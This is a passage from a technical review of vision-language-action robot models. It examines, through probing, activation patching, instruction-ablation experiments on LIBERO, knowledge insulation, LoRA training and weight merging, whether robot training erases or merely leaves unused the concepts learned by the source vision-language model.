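Kachaev and colleagues divide the robot models into two groups. Magma, Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 and InternVLA-M1 learned from image-and-text data alongside robot data, while OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0 learned mainly or only from robot data. The first group did better on average. Magma scored 94% on celebrities and 80% on traffic signs, which shows that a robot model can act on such concepts.

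Most of the difference between the groups comes from Magma, which averages 72% over the 12 categories, compared with 62% for Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 and 56% for InternVLA-M1. SpatialVLA, from the other group, also averages 56%. InternVLA-M1 should have scored higher than SpatialVLA if image-and-text data were enough to preserve concepts.

Magma differs from the others in more than its training data. Its developers built it as a general model for AI agents, with a different image encoder and language model from OpenVLA's. The results include no score for Magma before robot training, so it may have kept more of its concepts or started with more. Isolating the effect of the data would require training the same source VLM twice, with and without the image-and-text examples, and testing both versions.

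### Reading the answer from the layers

A robot that guesses may still have the answer in its activations. To check this, Kachaev and colleagues recorded activations from every layer of six robot models during Act2Answer episodes. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict which of the two pictures was correct, regardless of what the robot then did. For models with an action expert, they also probed the expert's layers at every step of generating a movement.

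The researchers probed for emotion, attributes, object states and counting. Probes in the middle layers of the vision-language part often did better than chance, but accuracy declined toward the layers that produce the action, often to near chance. The researchers interpret this decline as a bottleneck between understanding and movement.

They summarise it in a number called retention, which should compare the best probe in the action part with the best probe in the vision-language part. As printed, however, the formula has the accuracy of the action expert, $s^{\text{exp}}$, in both places:

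$$\frac{\max_n (s_n^{\text{exp}} - c)}{\max_n (s_n^{\text{exp}} - c) + \varepsilon}$$

Here $n$ is the layer, $c$ is the accuracy of guessing and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This would be almost exactly 1 for any model whose action part is above chance. The text of the paper and its project page both describe a ratio to the vision-language part, or backbone, so the formula must be

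$$\text{Retention} = \frac{\max_n (s_n^{\text{exp}} - c)}{\max_n (s_n^{\text{bb}} - c) + \varepsilon}$$

where $s_n^{\text{bb}}$ is the accuracy in layer $n$ of the backbone. For π0, the best probes reached 64.99% in the backbone and 55.40% in the action expert, which gives

$$\frac{55.40 - 50}{64.99 - 50} = \frac{5.40}{14.99} \approx 0.36$$

The paper reports 0.3620. For the other models, the same calculation comes within 0.03 of the reported value. The differences probably arise because the researchers averaged the four categories' ratios instead of dividing the averages.

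For OpenVLA, the best probes reached 68.71% in the backbone and 64.61% in what the paper calls the action part, a retention of 0.77. Yet the robot chose correctly in only 49% of episodes in these four categories. The answer seems to get much further through OpenVLA than through π0, where it seems to be lost before the action expert. Even so, OpenVLA does not seem to use the answer when choosing an action. Comparing the two models' retention is risky, though, because OpenVLA has no action expert and the paper does not define which of OpenVLA's activations make up the action part.

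### What the probes need

The numbers above are the highest accuracies across many layers, and picking the highest of many noisy results overstates the true accuracy. If each probe is tested on 60 episodes, a probe with no information has an expected accuracy of 50% and a standard error of 6.5 points, and the best of 18 such independent probes would reach about 62% on average. The overstatement should be smaller here because neighbouring layers resemble each other and the paper averages over four categories. Still, 65% for π0's backbone is weaker evidence than it seems. Choosing the best layer on one set of episodes and measuring its accuracy on another would remove this bias.

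A second check is to train the classifier on shuffled labels, the control that Nadaf used. OpenVLA's activations have 4,096 entries at each position, while a category has at most 300 episodes, so a linear classifier can fit nearly any labels on its training episodes, even random ones. The project page labels the accuracies as validation results, which implies that they come from episodes the classifier wasn't trained on. The run with shuffled labels should repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layer.

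The test episodes should also contain questions and photographs that are new to the probe. Act2Answer shows each pair of photographs in both layouts. If the probe is trained on one layout and tested on the other, it can learn which photograph was correct and detect which side it is on. It would then score well without any trace of the concept.

Even on new questions, a probe can succeed without using the instruction if every emotion question asks for the person who is smiling more, because it only has to detect the bigger smile. Half of the questions should ask for the person who is smiling less, so that each photograph is the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. A probe can then succeed only if the activations combine the picture with the instruction.

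The retention table covers only robot models, so it lacks the most important comparison, which is with the source VLM. If probes also reached 69% in Prismatic's middle layers, robot training would have removed nothing that these probes can detect. If they reached 95% there, robot training would have removed most of the readable information, even though OpenVLA's probes are above chance.

### VLMs also leave information unused

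A source VLM may itself answer wrongly even when its activations contain the right answer. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tested for this by asking two ordinary VLMs, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. When a model gave the wrong answer, they checked whether the right one could be read from its activations.

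Their method applies the logit lens to the image positions that show the object. For a yellow car, it ranks "yellow" against the other colour words and computes the share that rank below it, so eight out of ten gives a score of 0.8. The researchers average the scores over the positions to get one per layer, and a simple classifier uses these to predict whether the colour is present. A second probe checks whether the model has located the car. In both models, the image comes before the question in the input, so the image positions can't contain any information from the question.

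The controls are stricter than those for Act2Answer. The probe beat the corresponding alternatives on held-out examples and on colours, materials and shapes that it had never trained on. An ordinary linear probe did clearly worse on LLaVA and about as well on Qwen, but it needs training examples for every colour it has to detect.

By this measure, the information was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. To allow for mistakes by the probe, the researchers also added noise to the object and counted how often the probe then found nothing. If $m$ is the share of errors in which the probe finds nothing in the original image, and $m_-$ the share after adding noise, then the true share of errors with unused information is at least

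$$1 - \frac{m}{m_-}$$

For LLaVA, $m$ is 15.6% and the bound is 77.5%, which implies that $m_-$ is about 69%. For Qwen the bound is 61.0%.

The bound assumes that the probe fails to find information at least as often when it is really missing as it does with the noisy images. This assumption can be wrong. For example, a VLM that recognises a banana in a dim photograph may rank "yellow" highly because bananas are usually yellow, even if it has encoded nothing about this banana's colour. The noise hides the banana too, which removes that clue, so the probe fails more often with the noisy image than it would with the original photograph. The true share of unused information could then be below the bound.

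An intervention supports the main finding. Veikherman and colleagues increased attention from the text positions to the object, which corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found the information and 12% of the others. About three quarters of the supposedly fixable errors remained, so either the information was harder for the model to use than for the probe to read, or the probe sometimes gave false positives.

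These percentages don't apply to all of Act2Answer. Naming a celebrity takes knowledge as well as a clear view of a face, and Veikherman and colleagues say their method cannot cleanly separate missing visual information from missing knowledge in such questions. But their results show that even a model with no robot training can encode an answer and fail to give it.

This matters for the Act2Answer probes because in three of the four categories they covered, the source VLM, Prismatic, was itself close to guessing. It scored 59% on attributes, 61% on the state of objects and 52% on counting, and OpenVLA may have inherited whatever prevented Prismatic from answering. Probing celebrities and clocks would be much more informative. Prismatic got nearly all of those questions right, so if probes could still recover the answers from OpenVLA's activations, OpenVLA's failure to use them would very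 likely have arisen during robot training.

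## Instructions that are represented but not acted on

A probe can find the right answer in OpenVLA's middle layers even when the robot's choices are no better than chance, but it can't show whether later layers use that information. Activation patching tests this. A researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the instruction, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes.

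Let $M$ be a number computed from the output, such as the error between the predicted and the demonstrated movement. If the "clean" run has the original instruction and the "corrupt" run an altered one, the effect of layer $l$ is

$$E_l = M\big(a_l^{\text{corrupt}} \leftarrow a_l^{\text{clean}}\big) - M(\text{corrupt})$$

The first term is the error of the corrupt run after the clean activation has replaced its own at layer $l$.

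Suppose that an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for "bowl" and −1 for "mug", and the second gives a position in the image. A probe can read the object's name perfectly from the first entry, whether or not the next layer uses that entry. If the next layer computes the movement from the second entry alone, copying the first entry from a "bowl" run into a "mug" run doesn't change the movement. If the next layer also adds half of the first entry, the same copy shifts the movement by $0.5 \cdot 2 = 1$.

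The meaning of a patching result also depends on which layer is patched. Grant and colleagues recorded the last two layers of π0.5's action expert during one simulated task and wrote them into the model during another. The robot's actions resembled those of the recorded task more than those of the current one in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. On a physical arm, they also moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres, and the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. They conclude that the model learned movements tied to fixed coordinates, but the expert computes its output from its last layer, so overwriting that layer makes the robot roughly repeat the recorded movement, whatever the model has learned. On the physical arm they also reused the recorded random noise, which makes the repetition closer. Patching an earlier layer is more informative because the rest of the network can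 still respond to the current scene.

### Robots without an instruction

In an early abstract, Grant and colleagues report that robots succeeded about as often with an empty instruction as with the correct one ($p > 0.24$ for the difference), although the prompts could be distinguished with 99.3% accuracy using the models' internal states. They describe the language pathway as "read but not used". In a longer early version, they report that π0.5 succeeded 80% of the time on LIBERO-Goal with an empty instruction and 83% with the correct one.

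The 80% is very hard to believe. LIBERO-Goal has ten tasks in one shared scene, so a robot without an instruction can do no better than pick one of ten goals. Its average should be about 10% at most, unless small differences in the starting layout give the task away. An intermediate version by Grant and colleagues lists 0% for π0.5 in all four LIBERO suites. The latest version has 500 attempts behind each π0.5 figure and gives these success rates, with the correct instruction first and an empty one second:

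| Model | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91% → 32% | 91% → 55% | 93% → 6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 92% → 58% | 98% → 12% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 98% → 48% | 94% → 10% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | not reported | 97% → 0% |
| SmolVLA | 89% → 0% | not reported | not reported |

Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, had already found a similar pattern in the original π0. With a blank instruction, its success rate fell from 98% to 28% on LIBERO-Object and from 95% to 16% on LIBERO-Goal.

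Whether vision "dominates" depends largely on the test. In LIBERO-Object, the scene layout nearly determines the task, so OpenVLA-OFT does almost as well without the instruction. When ten goals share a scene, all four models tested need the instruction.

SmolVLA doesn't fit this account. It failed all 500 attempts on LIBERO-Object with an empty instruction, and it also failed with a single token or irrelevant text. An empty instruction removes information, but a model may fail only because it saw nothing like it in training. A version of SmolVLA trained on MetaWorld, another set of simulated tasks, had an 82% success rate on easy tasks without an instruction, compared with 85% with one. On hard tasks, removing the instruction lowered the success rate from 62% to 41%. Grant and colleagues classify the hard tasks as more visually ambiguous, but these tasks may differ in other ways too.

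The 99.3% is also weaker evidence than it seems. A linear probe on π0.5's PaliGemma part reached that accuracy when sorting prompts into categories such as correct, empty and negated, and telling an empty prompt from a sentence requires no understanding of the sentence. When the probe had to identify the robot's goal instead, accuracy peaked at 76.4% in PaliGemma and 66.4% in the action expert. The paper's latest version claims more than 99% for prompt categories in every model with language, but its table of probe results lists that test only for π0.5. For OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T, the table lists how well a probe identifies the task, which the image may reveal.

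### Putting the instruction back

The early argument for vision also relied on patching. Grant and colleagues injected what they call visual activations into runs with an empty instruction, and the actions became nearly identical to the normal ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.999. Without the injection, the similarity was 0.775 for π0.5.

However, the injection may simply have restored the instruction, because the injected activations came from runs with the correct instruction and from PaliGemma, which processes text as well as images. In the latest version, the injection recovered 88% of the success that π0.5 had lost on LIBERO-Goal, 69% on LIBERO-Object and 62% on LIBERO-Spatial, though the LIBERO-Spatial gain could be due to chance. The recovery was largest where the task is hardest to infer from the image, which fits the idea that the injection restored the instruction better than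 the idea that the image dominates.

Another early result can be interpreted the same way. Grant and colleagues ran π0.5 in one scene with two different instructions and copied activations from the second run into the first. The robot then followed the second run's behaviour in 93.3% of cases. They took this as vision overriding language, but both runs start from the same scene, so at first only the instruction can make their activations differ.

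The latest version's experiment with filler words, which also tested the SAEs, separates the two influences much better. The filler has as many tokens as the instruction, so every other token keeps its position, and the researchers edited one PaliGemma layer at the instruction positions only. One edit inserted the average activations from runs with the true instruction. Another added a single direction, the average difference between the true instruction and the filler. These are π0.5's results on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks:

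| Condition | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Filler, no edit | 12 of 150 |
| True instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler, with the true instruction's activations | 137 of 150 |
| Filler, with a single direction added | 113 of 150 |
| Filler, with a random direction of equal length | 6 of 150 |
| Filler, with another task's edit | 2 of 150 |

This is strong evidence that π0.5 uses its representation of the instruction. The edit worked at layers 2 and 5, but an initial trial at layers 9 and 13 found no effect, so the instruction probably has its main effect in the early layers. SmolVLA succeeded in 44 of 50 episodes with the restored activations, and GR00T succeeded in 93 of 100 with a version of the edit that keeps the positions separate. The edit made little difference to OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded in 8 of 30 episodes, compared with 6 with the filler. It succeeded in all 30 with the true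 instruction, so it evidently uses language in a way this edit didn't capture.

The activations came from the same tasks in the same scenes. They can therefore show that the instruction selects one of the robot's learned movements, but not that the robot understands the individual words, since an arbitrary code for each task might work just as well.

### Instructions with the wrong words

Wrong instructions test this more directly. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 attempts, compared with 86.7% under the normal instruction. When they named the wrong object, GR00T's success at the original task fell from 93% to 50% on LIBERO-Object and from 97% to 0% on LIBERO-Goal. X-VLA completed the original task in 60% to 90% of attempts on LIBERO-Object and 4% to 10% on LIBERO-Goal. A low score on the original task may mean that the robot followed the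 new instruction, so evaluations also need to record what the robot did instead.

They also report that changing the object's name had no significant effect on where the robot's hand ended up under π0.5, even on LIBERO-Goal. This is hard to reconcile with π0.5's 93% success rate there, because the ten goals require the hand to go to different places and only the instruction distinguishes them. Pooling attempts from different tasks might have hidden the effect.

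*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* examines wording in finer detail, using 10,000 recorded moments from the ten long tasks of LIBERO-10. It tests five kinds of change:

- a synonym for a noun or verb
- a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- the opposite direction, such as "right plate" for "left plate"
- an object that appears in no LIBERO scene
- an empty instruction

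The measurements come from the attention outputs in each layer of π0.5's action expert and GR00T N1.7's action decoder. $M$ is the flow-matching error relative to the demonstrated movement. Real patching requires a separate run for every layer, so the study first uses attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from one gradient:

$$E_l \approx \big(a_l^{\text{clean}} - a_l^{\text{corrupt}}\big)\cdot \nabla_{a_l} M$$

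If the error rises by 0.3 for each unit increase in an entry, and the entry differs by 2 between the runs, the estimated effect is 0.6. The estimate is accurate only if the error changes at a roughly constant rate between the two activations.

Reversing the direction in an instruction had the largest estimated effect in the early layers of both models, and leaving the instruction empty also had a clear effect. Using synonyms or more general words had less effect. Surprisingly, so did naming an object that wasn't there, which in GR00T had almost the same effect as using a synonym. π0.5 was slightly more sensitive to verbs than to nouns, while GR00T was slightly more sensitive to nouns.

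In GR00T, the effects were concentrated in roughly the first ten of its 32 layers, with peaks that follow the layers where information from the VLM enters. In π0.5, they appeared in the first layers, around layer 6 and after layer 12. The map for π0.5 is much less certain, because its estimates had a correlation of only 0.089 with real patching of selected layers, compared with 0.946 for GR00T. For opposite directions, real patching of four π0.5 layers gave effects of about −0.05 to −0.35, where the estimates were close to zero.

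The sizes of the effects are safer to rely on than their signs. Since $M$ is an error, a negative effect should mean that restoring the original activation improved the prediction, as expected if the model uses the instruction. But the study's discussion of late layers interprets negative effects in the opposite way.

Another weakness of the comparison between kinds of wording is that the results for directions come from fewer tasks, because the researchers left out moments whose instruction contained no direction word. Direction words may generally matter more than nouns, or the instruction may matter most in the tasks that use direction words. Comparing all five changes on the same moments would separate these explanations.

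The study also measured how similar the arrangement of activations was before and after each change. In GR00T, reversing a direction had some of the largest effects on the predicted movement but changed this arrangement relatively little. The size of a change in the representation therefore doesn't reliably indicate its effect on movement. Neither does a probe's accuracy, which can be perfect for a difference that has no effect.

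These tests compare each predicted action with the original demonstration, without running it on the robot. If "left plate" becomes "right plate" in the instruction, the error will rise whether the model correctly predicts a move to the right or just predicts less accurately. The researchers therefore say that their results show whether language influences the action, not whether the model interprets it correctly.

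### Combining tasks that the robot already knows

Li's experiments suggest that π0 contains task representations that it can use but doesn't combine by itself. For each LIBERO task, Li averaged π0's internal vectors at the text positions over 20 demonstrations. When the instruction was blank, adding this average to π0's activations raised the success rate from 28% to 94% on LIBERO-Object and from 16% to 82% on LIBERO-Goal.

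Li also converted some of these vectors back into tokens and used them as instructions. On LIBERO-Spatial, the robot achieved 98% success with tokens from an early layer and 68% with tokens from two layers later. It did so even though most of the prompts were unreadable to people, with a few recognizable words such as "black" and "plate".

The main experiment combined tasks. π0 had learned to put the cream cheese in the bowl and the bowl on top of the cabinet, but it usually failed when an instruction combined parts of two such tasks, as in putting the cream cheese on top of the cabinet. Let $T_1$ and $T_2$ be the averages for the two known tasks, and let $\alpha$ rise from 0 to 1 during the attempt. Li's intervention on an internal vector $h$ simplifies to

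$$h' = h + (1 - 2\alpha)(T_1 - T_2)$$

At the start, this method adds the first task and subtracts the second. Halfway through, it adds nothing, and at the end it adds the second task and subtracts the first. On 20 new combinations with ten attempts each, success rose from 9% to 83%. Without it, none of the four robot models Li tested exceeded 21%.

This is good evidence that a model can fail to follow an instruction without having lost the necessary representations. But Li supplied part of the skill by choosing the two tasks and the speed of the transition. A much simpler method reached 69% by giving π0 the first task's instruction and switching to the second's partway through. Most of the gain therefore came from telling the robot what to do at each stage, which requires no change to its activations.

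The parts that Li combined may also be places rather than objects. In one test, the orange juice stood where the wine bottle had been during training, and the bottle stood elsewhere. When given representations from a wine bottle task, π0 picked up the orange juice. Across four tasks with swapped objects, this kind of intervention succeeded 85% of the time.

A test on LIBERO-Object supports the same conclusion without changing any activations. The benchmark's demonstrations put the target either in the centre or in the top right corner. Li used the instruction "pick up the cream cheese" for every central target and "pick up the alphabet soup" for every corner target. Four robot models still picked up the target in 86% to 99% of attempts, although the object named in the instruction was often elsewhere in the scene. When Li moved the targets to new positions, all four models scored 0%. The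 arm went to the old position and picked up whatever was there.

### Lost concepts and concepts that training made unnecessary

These failures don't show that π0 lost the concept of cream cheese. In its LIBERO training, the name told the robot which position to go to, and the robot never had to recognise the object. Let $S$ be the scene, $L$ the instruction and $A$ the demonstrated movement. The most that the instruction can add to the prediction of the movement is

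$$I(A;L\mid S) = H(A\mid S) - H(A\mid S,L)$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty. With ten equally common goals in one scene and a distinct movement for each, this is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits per demonstration. If every scene comes with only one task, it is zero, and a model can reach the lowest possible loss without using a single word. It may still come to rely on the words, as π0.5 evidently did on LIBERO-Object, because training doesn't reward ignoring them either.

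The same reasoning applies to single words. A demonstration normally shows the robot doing what its instruction says, so π0.5 gets no examples in which "not" changes the correct movement. It could represent negation perfectly without having learned to use it when moving the arm. Its failure to obey "do not" therefore doesn't show whether robot training damaged PaliGemma's concept of negation.

Probes should do worse on the robot model than on its source VLM only if robot training destroyed the concept, rather than leaving it intact but unused. The robot should also learn to act on an unused concept more easily than a lost one. For example, if the model still distinguishes mugs from teapots, a few demonstrations in which the movement depends on other object names might be enough for the robot to choose correctly between the two, even if neither word appears in any robot training instruction.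 A robot that had lost the distinction would have to relearn it from examples of mugs and teapots.

The failures on Act2Answer are ambiguous in the same way, even though the robot needs the instruction there. In OpenVLA's robot recordings, the correct movement probably never depended on a celebrity's name, so the model might have guessed even if it could still tell the faces apart.

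## Training methods that keep or restore the original model's abilities

OpenVLA does much worse than Prismatic on most of the concepts tested, but comparing the two cannot show why, because robot training changes several things at once. In models such as π0, for example, an untrained action expert contributes to the gradients, the quantities that determine how training changes each weight. To find out how much each change matters, researchers have to make one and keep the rest the same:

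| Possible cause of forgetting | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| New output tokens | the same training with actions written as words |
| Full updates on narrow data | small updates instead of full ones, or the same updates with images and text mixed in |
| Gradients from an untrained action expert | the same model with these gradients blocked |

### Writing actions as words

Hancock and colleagues built a robot model, VLM2VLA, from the 12-billion-parameter VLM Gemma-3 without adding action tokens. They used recordings of a WidowX arm, which another model, Gemini 2.5, split into steps and described in words. VLM2VLA first writes a list of subtasks. For each one it then writes roughly which way the arm should go, followed by the exact movements. For the subtask "Grasp the Yellow Pepper", one of these movements is

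`[0.007, -0.002, -0.045, 1.0]`

This means 7 millimetres forward, 2 to the right and 45 down, with the gripper open. Gemma-3 could already write such numbers, so Hancock and colleagues expected a small update to be enough.

They used LoRA, which leaves each weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices. With their settings,

$$W' = W + 2BA$$

where $A$ has 16 rows and $B$ has 16 columns. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, training adjusts 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million. If an input $x$ has no component along any row of $A$, then $Ax = 0$ and the matrix treats $x$ exactly as before. LoRA doesn't limit how large the change is for other inputs.

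For comparison, Hancock and colleagues trained a second version in the same way on the same data, but replaced the digits 0 to 9 in the movements with Gemma-3's ten least likely tokens. These are some of the question-answering scores:

| Benchmark | Prismatic | OpenVLA | Gemma-3 | VLM2VLA, action tokens | VLM2VLA, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 35.0 | 26.3 | 46.0 | 45.9 | 42.7 |
| AI2D | 54.6 | 0 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 74.0 |
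| TextVQA | 42.5 | 0 | 68.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| ChartQA | 16.7 | 0 | 55.1 | 41.8 | 58.3 |
| RealWorldQA | 30.8 | 0 | 50.6 | 44.5 | 43.3 |

Averaged over all 12 benchmarks, the version with words kept 96% of Gemma-3's score and the version with action tokens kept 91%. New output tokens therefore did little damage when the update was small. But this is a mild test, because the action-token version still wrote its subtasks and directions in words. A stricter test would train a model to output only action tokens.

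Hancock and colleagues credit LoRA with most of the retention. This is plausible, but none of the other teams' robot models in their comparison started from Gemma-3. The closest match is ECoT, a variant of OpenVLA that writes out its reasoning before it acts. Its robot data came from the same collection as VLM2VLA's, and it scored below 5 on 10 of the 12 benchmarks. But ECoT is built on Prismatic and outputs action tokens, so it differs from VLM2VLA in more than the use of LoRA. Training all of Gemma-3's weights on the same text would isolate the effect of LoRA. OpenVLA's zeros exaggerate its loss of knowledge, since guessing would score about 25% on AI2D, a multiple-choice test.

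On a real WidowX arm, OpenVLA was best at the two familiar tasks, picking up a carrot and putting it on a plate. VLM2VLA did better with instructions in Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi, and when told to pick up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who doesn't appear in the robot data. It succeeded in 60% of 30 attempts at the Ash Ketchum task, compared with 30% for the version with action tokens. That difference has a 95% margin of error of about 24 percentage points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain.

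The two versions answered questions about equally well, so the result suggests that a concept can survive training without a working connection to the action tokens. But a 60% success rate isn't strong evidence that VLM2VLA recognised the character, because the right object was always a carrot or an eggplant. A robot that picked one of the two at random and never dropped it would succeed half the time.

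VLM2VLA also relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared images from before and after each movement and decided whether the robot should repeat the subtask. Gemini might have detected a wrong object, which makes the comparison with OpenVLA uneven. The method is slow, taking a median of 6.1 seconds to generate each set of movements, and it can't rotate the gripper.

### Blocking gradients from the action expert

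Training a VLM together with an untrained action expert can damage the VLM's features even when they are correct. Suppose the VLM outputs a feature $k = 1$, which correctly indicates a movement of 1, and the expert multiplies it by a random starting weight $w = -1$. The squared error is $(wk - 1)^2 = 4$, and its derivative with respect to $k$ is $2w(wk-1) = 4$. Training therefore lowers $k$, although only $w$ was wrong.

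Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, propose a way to prevent this for the π0 family at Physical Intelligence. The expert receives keys $K$ and values $V$ that the VLM's attention layers compute. If $\theta$ stands for the VLM's weights, the expert's loss changes them through

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{expert}}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{expert}}}{\partial K}\frac{\partial K}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial L_{\text{expert}}}{\partial V}\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta}$$

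Knowledge insulation treats $K$ and $V$ as constants when computing this gradient, so both terms become zero. *FineART* (2026) notes in its derivation that this changes which weights receive gradients but not what the model computes. The VLM still has to learn features useful for movement, so it trains on FAST action tokens at the same time, along with images and text. On the robot, only the expert generates movement.

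Joint training is the cleanest comparison because it is the same method without the blocking. When a robot arm had to put household items in a drawer in an unfamiliar room, the jointly trained model had trouble following instructions, and the insulated model did much better. On a table-clearing task, joint training also worked well in a model trained only for that type of robot, but a version trained on many types of robot completed less of the task with joint training than with insulation.

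The harm from these gradients also depends on the other training data. Leaving out the image-and-text data affected instruction following most in the jointly trained model. With that data, the model could follow instructions well even when the gradients were not blocked. Driess and colleagues think the data protects the VLM's representations from interference.

These tests measure what the robot does, so they can't show that blocking the expert's gradients preserved particular concepts. Without blocking, those gradients might have trained the VLM to rely on the image and ignore the instruction, rather than erasing concepts. Driess and colleagues say that the insulated model still sometimes ignores instructions, probably because of correlations in the robot data. Asking the models trained with and without blocking the same questions about photographs, or training the same probes on both, would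 help distinguish lost concepts from unused ones.

It is also unclear whether the expert's random initialization or its continuous loss causes the problem. Another model in the comparison, adapted from Transfusion, generates continuous actions with the VLM's own weights and adds only small new layers. It followed instructions better than π0, which suggests that the random initialization is the cause. A more direct test would block the expert's gradients from reaching the VLM until the expert works, then unblock them. If instruction following then stayed the same, the random initialization would be the likely cause.

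π0.5 comes close to this test but doesn't settle it. According to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), it retains instruction following better than π0 even though the expert's gradients reach the VLM. Its VLM learns FAST tokens before the expert is added, but the expert still starts from random weights. The earlier training may have made the VLM less vulnerable. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) still lists damage from an untrained expert as a current design problem.

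### Mixing in images and text

If narrow data causes forgetting, continuing to train on images and text should reduce it. Driess and colleagues found that image-and-text data helped a mobile robot move objects that were absent from its robot data, and was particularly important for going to the right object. This is better evidence about concepts than the table task, because the robot couldn't have learned these objects from the robot data.

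In another study, *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), mixing did not preserve question answering. The study tested Qwen3-VL on POPE, which asks whether a given object is in a picture. After training on robot data alone, the score fell from 88.87% to 0.04%, and mixing in an equal amount of visual questions and answers did not prevent the decline. Like OpenVLA's zeros, a score so far below guessing mainly shows that the model had stopped giving usable answers.

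Hancock and colleagues also tested two released robot models that had trained on images and text. π0.5 scored 10.0 on TextVQA and 24.0 on MMMU. On MME, which asks yes-or-no questions, it scored 1,061.9, not far below Gemma-3's 1,182.3. MolmoAct scored 55.9 on ChartQA but 2.0 on AI2D. Lost concepts alone don't easily explain these uneven results. The form of the answer probably matters a great deal, and a model may still be able to answer in one form after losing the ability to answer in another.

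Whether mixing works probably depends on the proportions, the kind of text and how long training lasts. Dalal and colleagues use one web example for every three robot examples in their reimplementation of knowledge insulation, while the Qwen3-VL test uses equal numbers. Magma's high scores on Act2Answer don't show which mixtures work. Finding out would require training the same VLM on several mixtures and giving each resulting model both a text test and a robot test.

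### Merging the two models after training

Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, try to undo the loss afterwards. They take a finished robot model and its source VLM, PaliGemma, and compute how robot training changed each weight matrix. Singular value decomposition splits this change into separate directions:

$$W_{\text{VLA}} - W_{\text{VLM}} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

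Here $\sigma_k$ is the size of the $k$-th direction, with the largest first, and the vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ define it. The merged matrix keeps a share $\alpha_k$ of each one:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_{\text{VLM}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_k \le 1$$

Setting all the shares to 0 gives PaliGemma, and setting them all to 1 gives the robot model. When a change has two directions of sizes 3 and 1, the shares $(0, 1)$ discard the larger direction and keep the smaller.

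Aissi and colleagues train only these shares, about 380,000 numbers, which takes three hours on one graphics processor. The loss rewards the merged model for reproducing captions that PaliGemma wrote for LIBERO images and movements that the robot model predicted. Two further terms keep its outputs close to those of the two original models. These are the results, with LIBERO averaged over three suites:

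| Model | Caption score (ROUGE-L) | Questions (VQAv2) | LIBERO success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 33.6 | 53.8% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 1.2 | 9.9% | 80% |
| π0-FAST, merged | 18.6 | 28.9% | 71% |
| π0.5 | 9.4 | 8.2% | 91% |
| π0.5, merged | 29.5 | 48.7% | 90% |

With π0.5, merging restored most of the captioning and question-answering ability and barely lowered success on LIBERO. Success dropped more on three kitchen tasks from another simulator, RoboCasa, where the average fell from 51% to 45% for π0.5 and from 78% to 65% for π0-FAST. Simpler mixtures did much worse. Averaging the weights of PaliGemma and π0-FAST equally gave 0% success on LIBERO, and learning one mixing ratio per layer for π0.5 gave about 4%.

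π0-FAST's scores also bear on the cause of forgetting. It has no action expert, so an expert's gradients can't explain why its score on questions is 44 points below PaliGemma's. Yet Driess and colleagues found that π0-FAST follows instructions well. They trained their own version, so the match isn't exact, but following instructions evidently doesn't require the ability to answer questions in text.

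### Recovered or copied back?

The return of these abilities doesn't show that the robot model still had them, because the merging formula contains PaliGemma's weights. Setting the shares to 0 would restore PaliGemma's version of a matrix even if robot training had erased every trace of it. For π0.5, the average share was exactly 0 for the 200 largest directions, so the merged model has PaliGemma's weights in those directions. PaliGemma also supplied the captions and word probabilities used as training targets. Without the term that keeps the word probabilities close to PaliGemma's, the caption score was only 7.9.

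Aissi and colleagues also varied the number of available directions. With 16 per matrix, captions had nearly recovered but LIBERO success was 0%, and success above 90% required at least 1,024. They conclude that language recovery needs only a few dominant directions, but their method sets all the other directions to PaliGemma's values. With 16 directions, the model is therefore PaliGemma with a small change, and most of its language ability was never removed. The LIBERO result is more informative because it shows that the change needed for control is spread over many directions.

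Not every robot model needs a large update. VLM2VLA controlled an arm with an update limited to 16 directions per matrix. Cutting a finished update down to its 16 largest directions is much more restrictive than training with only 16 directions from the start.

Merging shows that much of π0.5's loss of text ability was unnecessary for LIBERO, because a single set of weights can handle both text tasks and LIBERO. It doesn't show that the restored concepts guide the robot, because Aissi and colleagues tested no unfamiliar objects or concepts in their robot tasks.

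A test of whether π0.5 itself still contains PaliGemma's concepts would have to exclude PaliGemma's weights and outputs. Researchers could briefly train π0.5 to name some objects in photographs, then test it on objects that appear neither in this training nor in the robot data. If it named these correctly and a similar network without PaliGemma's pre-training didn't, the knowledge must have remained in π0.5.

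The merging study also reports the cosine similarity between PaliGemma's weight matrices and those of the robot models, which the comparison of token lists does not include. The similarity was 0.80 to 0.85 in the earliest layers and 0.65 to 0.70 in the deepest. If two matrices have equal length and a similarity of 0.7, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2 - 2 \cdot 0.7} \approx 0.77$ times that length. So small weight changes probably don't explain why PaliGemma and π0-FAST have similar rates of semantic neurons. However, these figures are for whole matrices, and individual value vectors may have changed much less.

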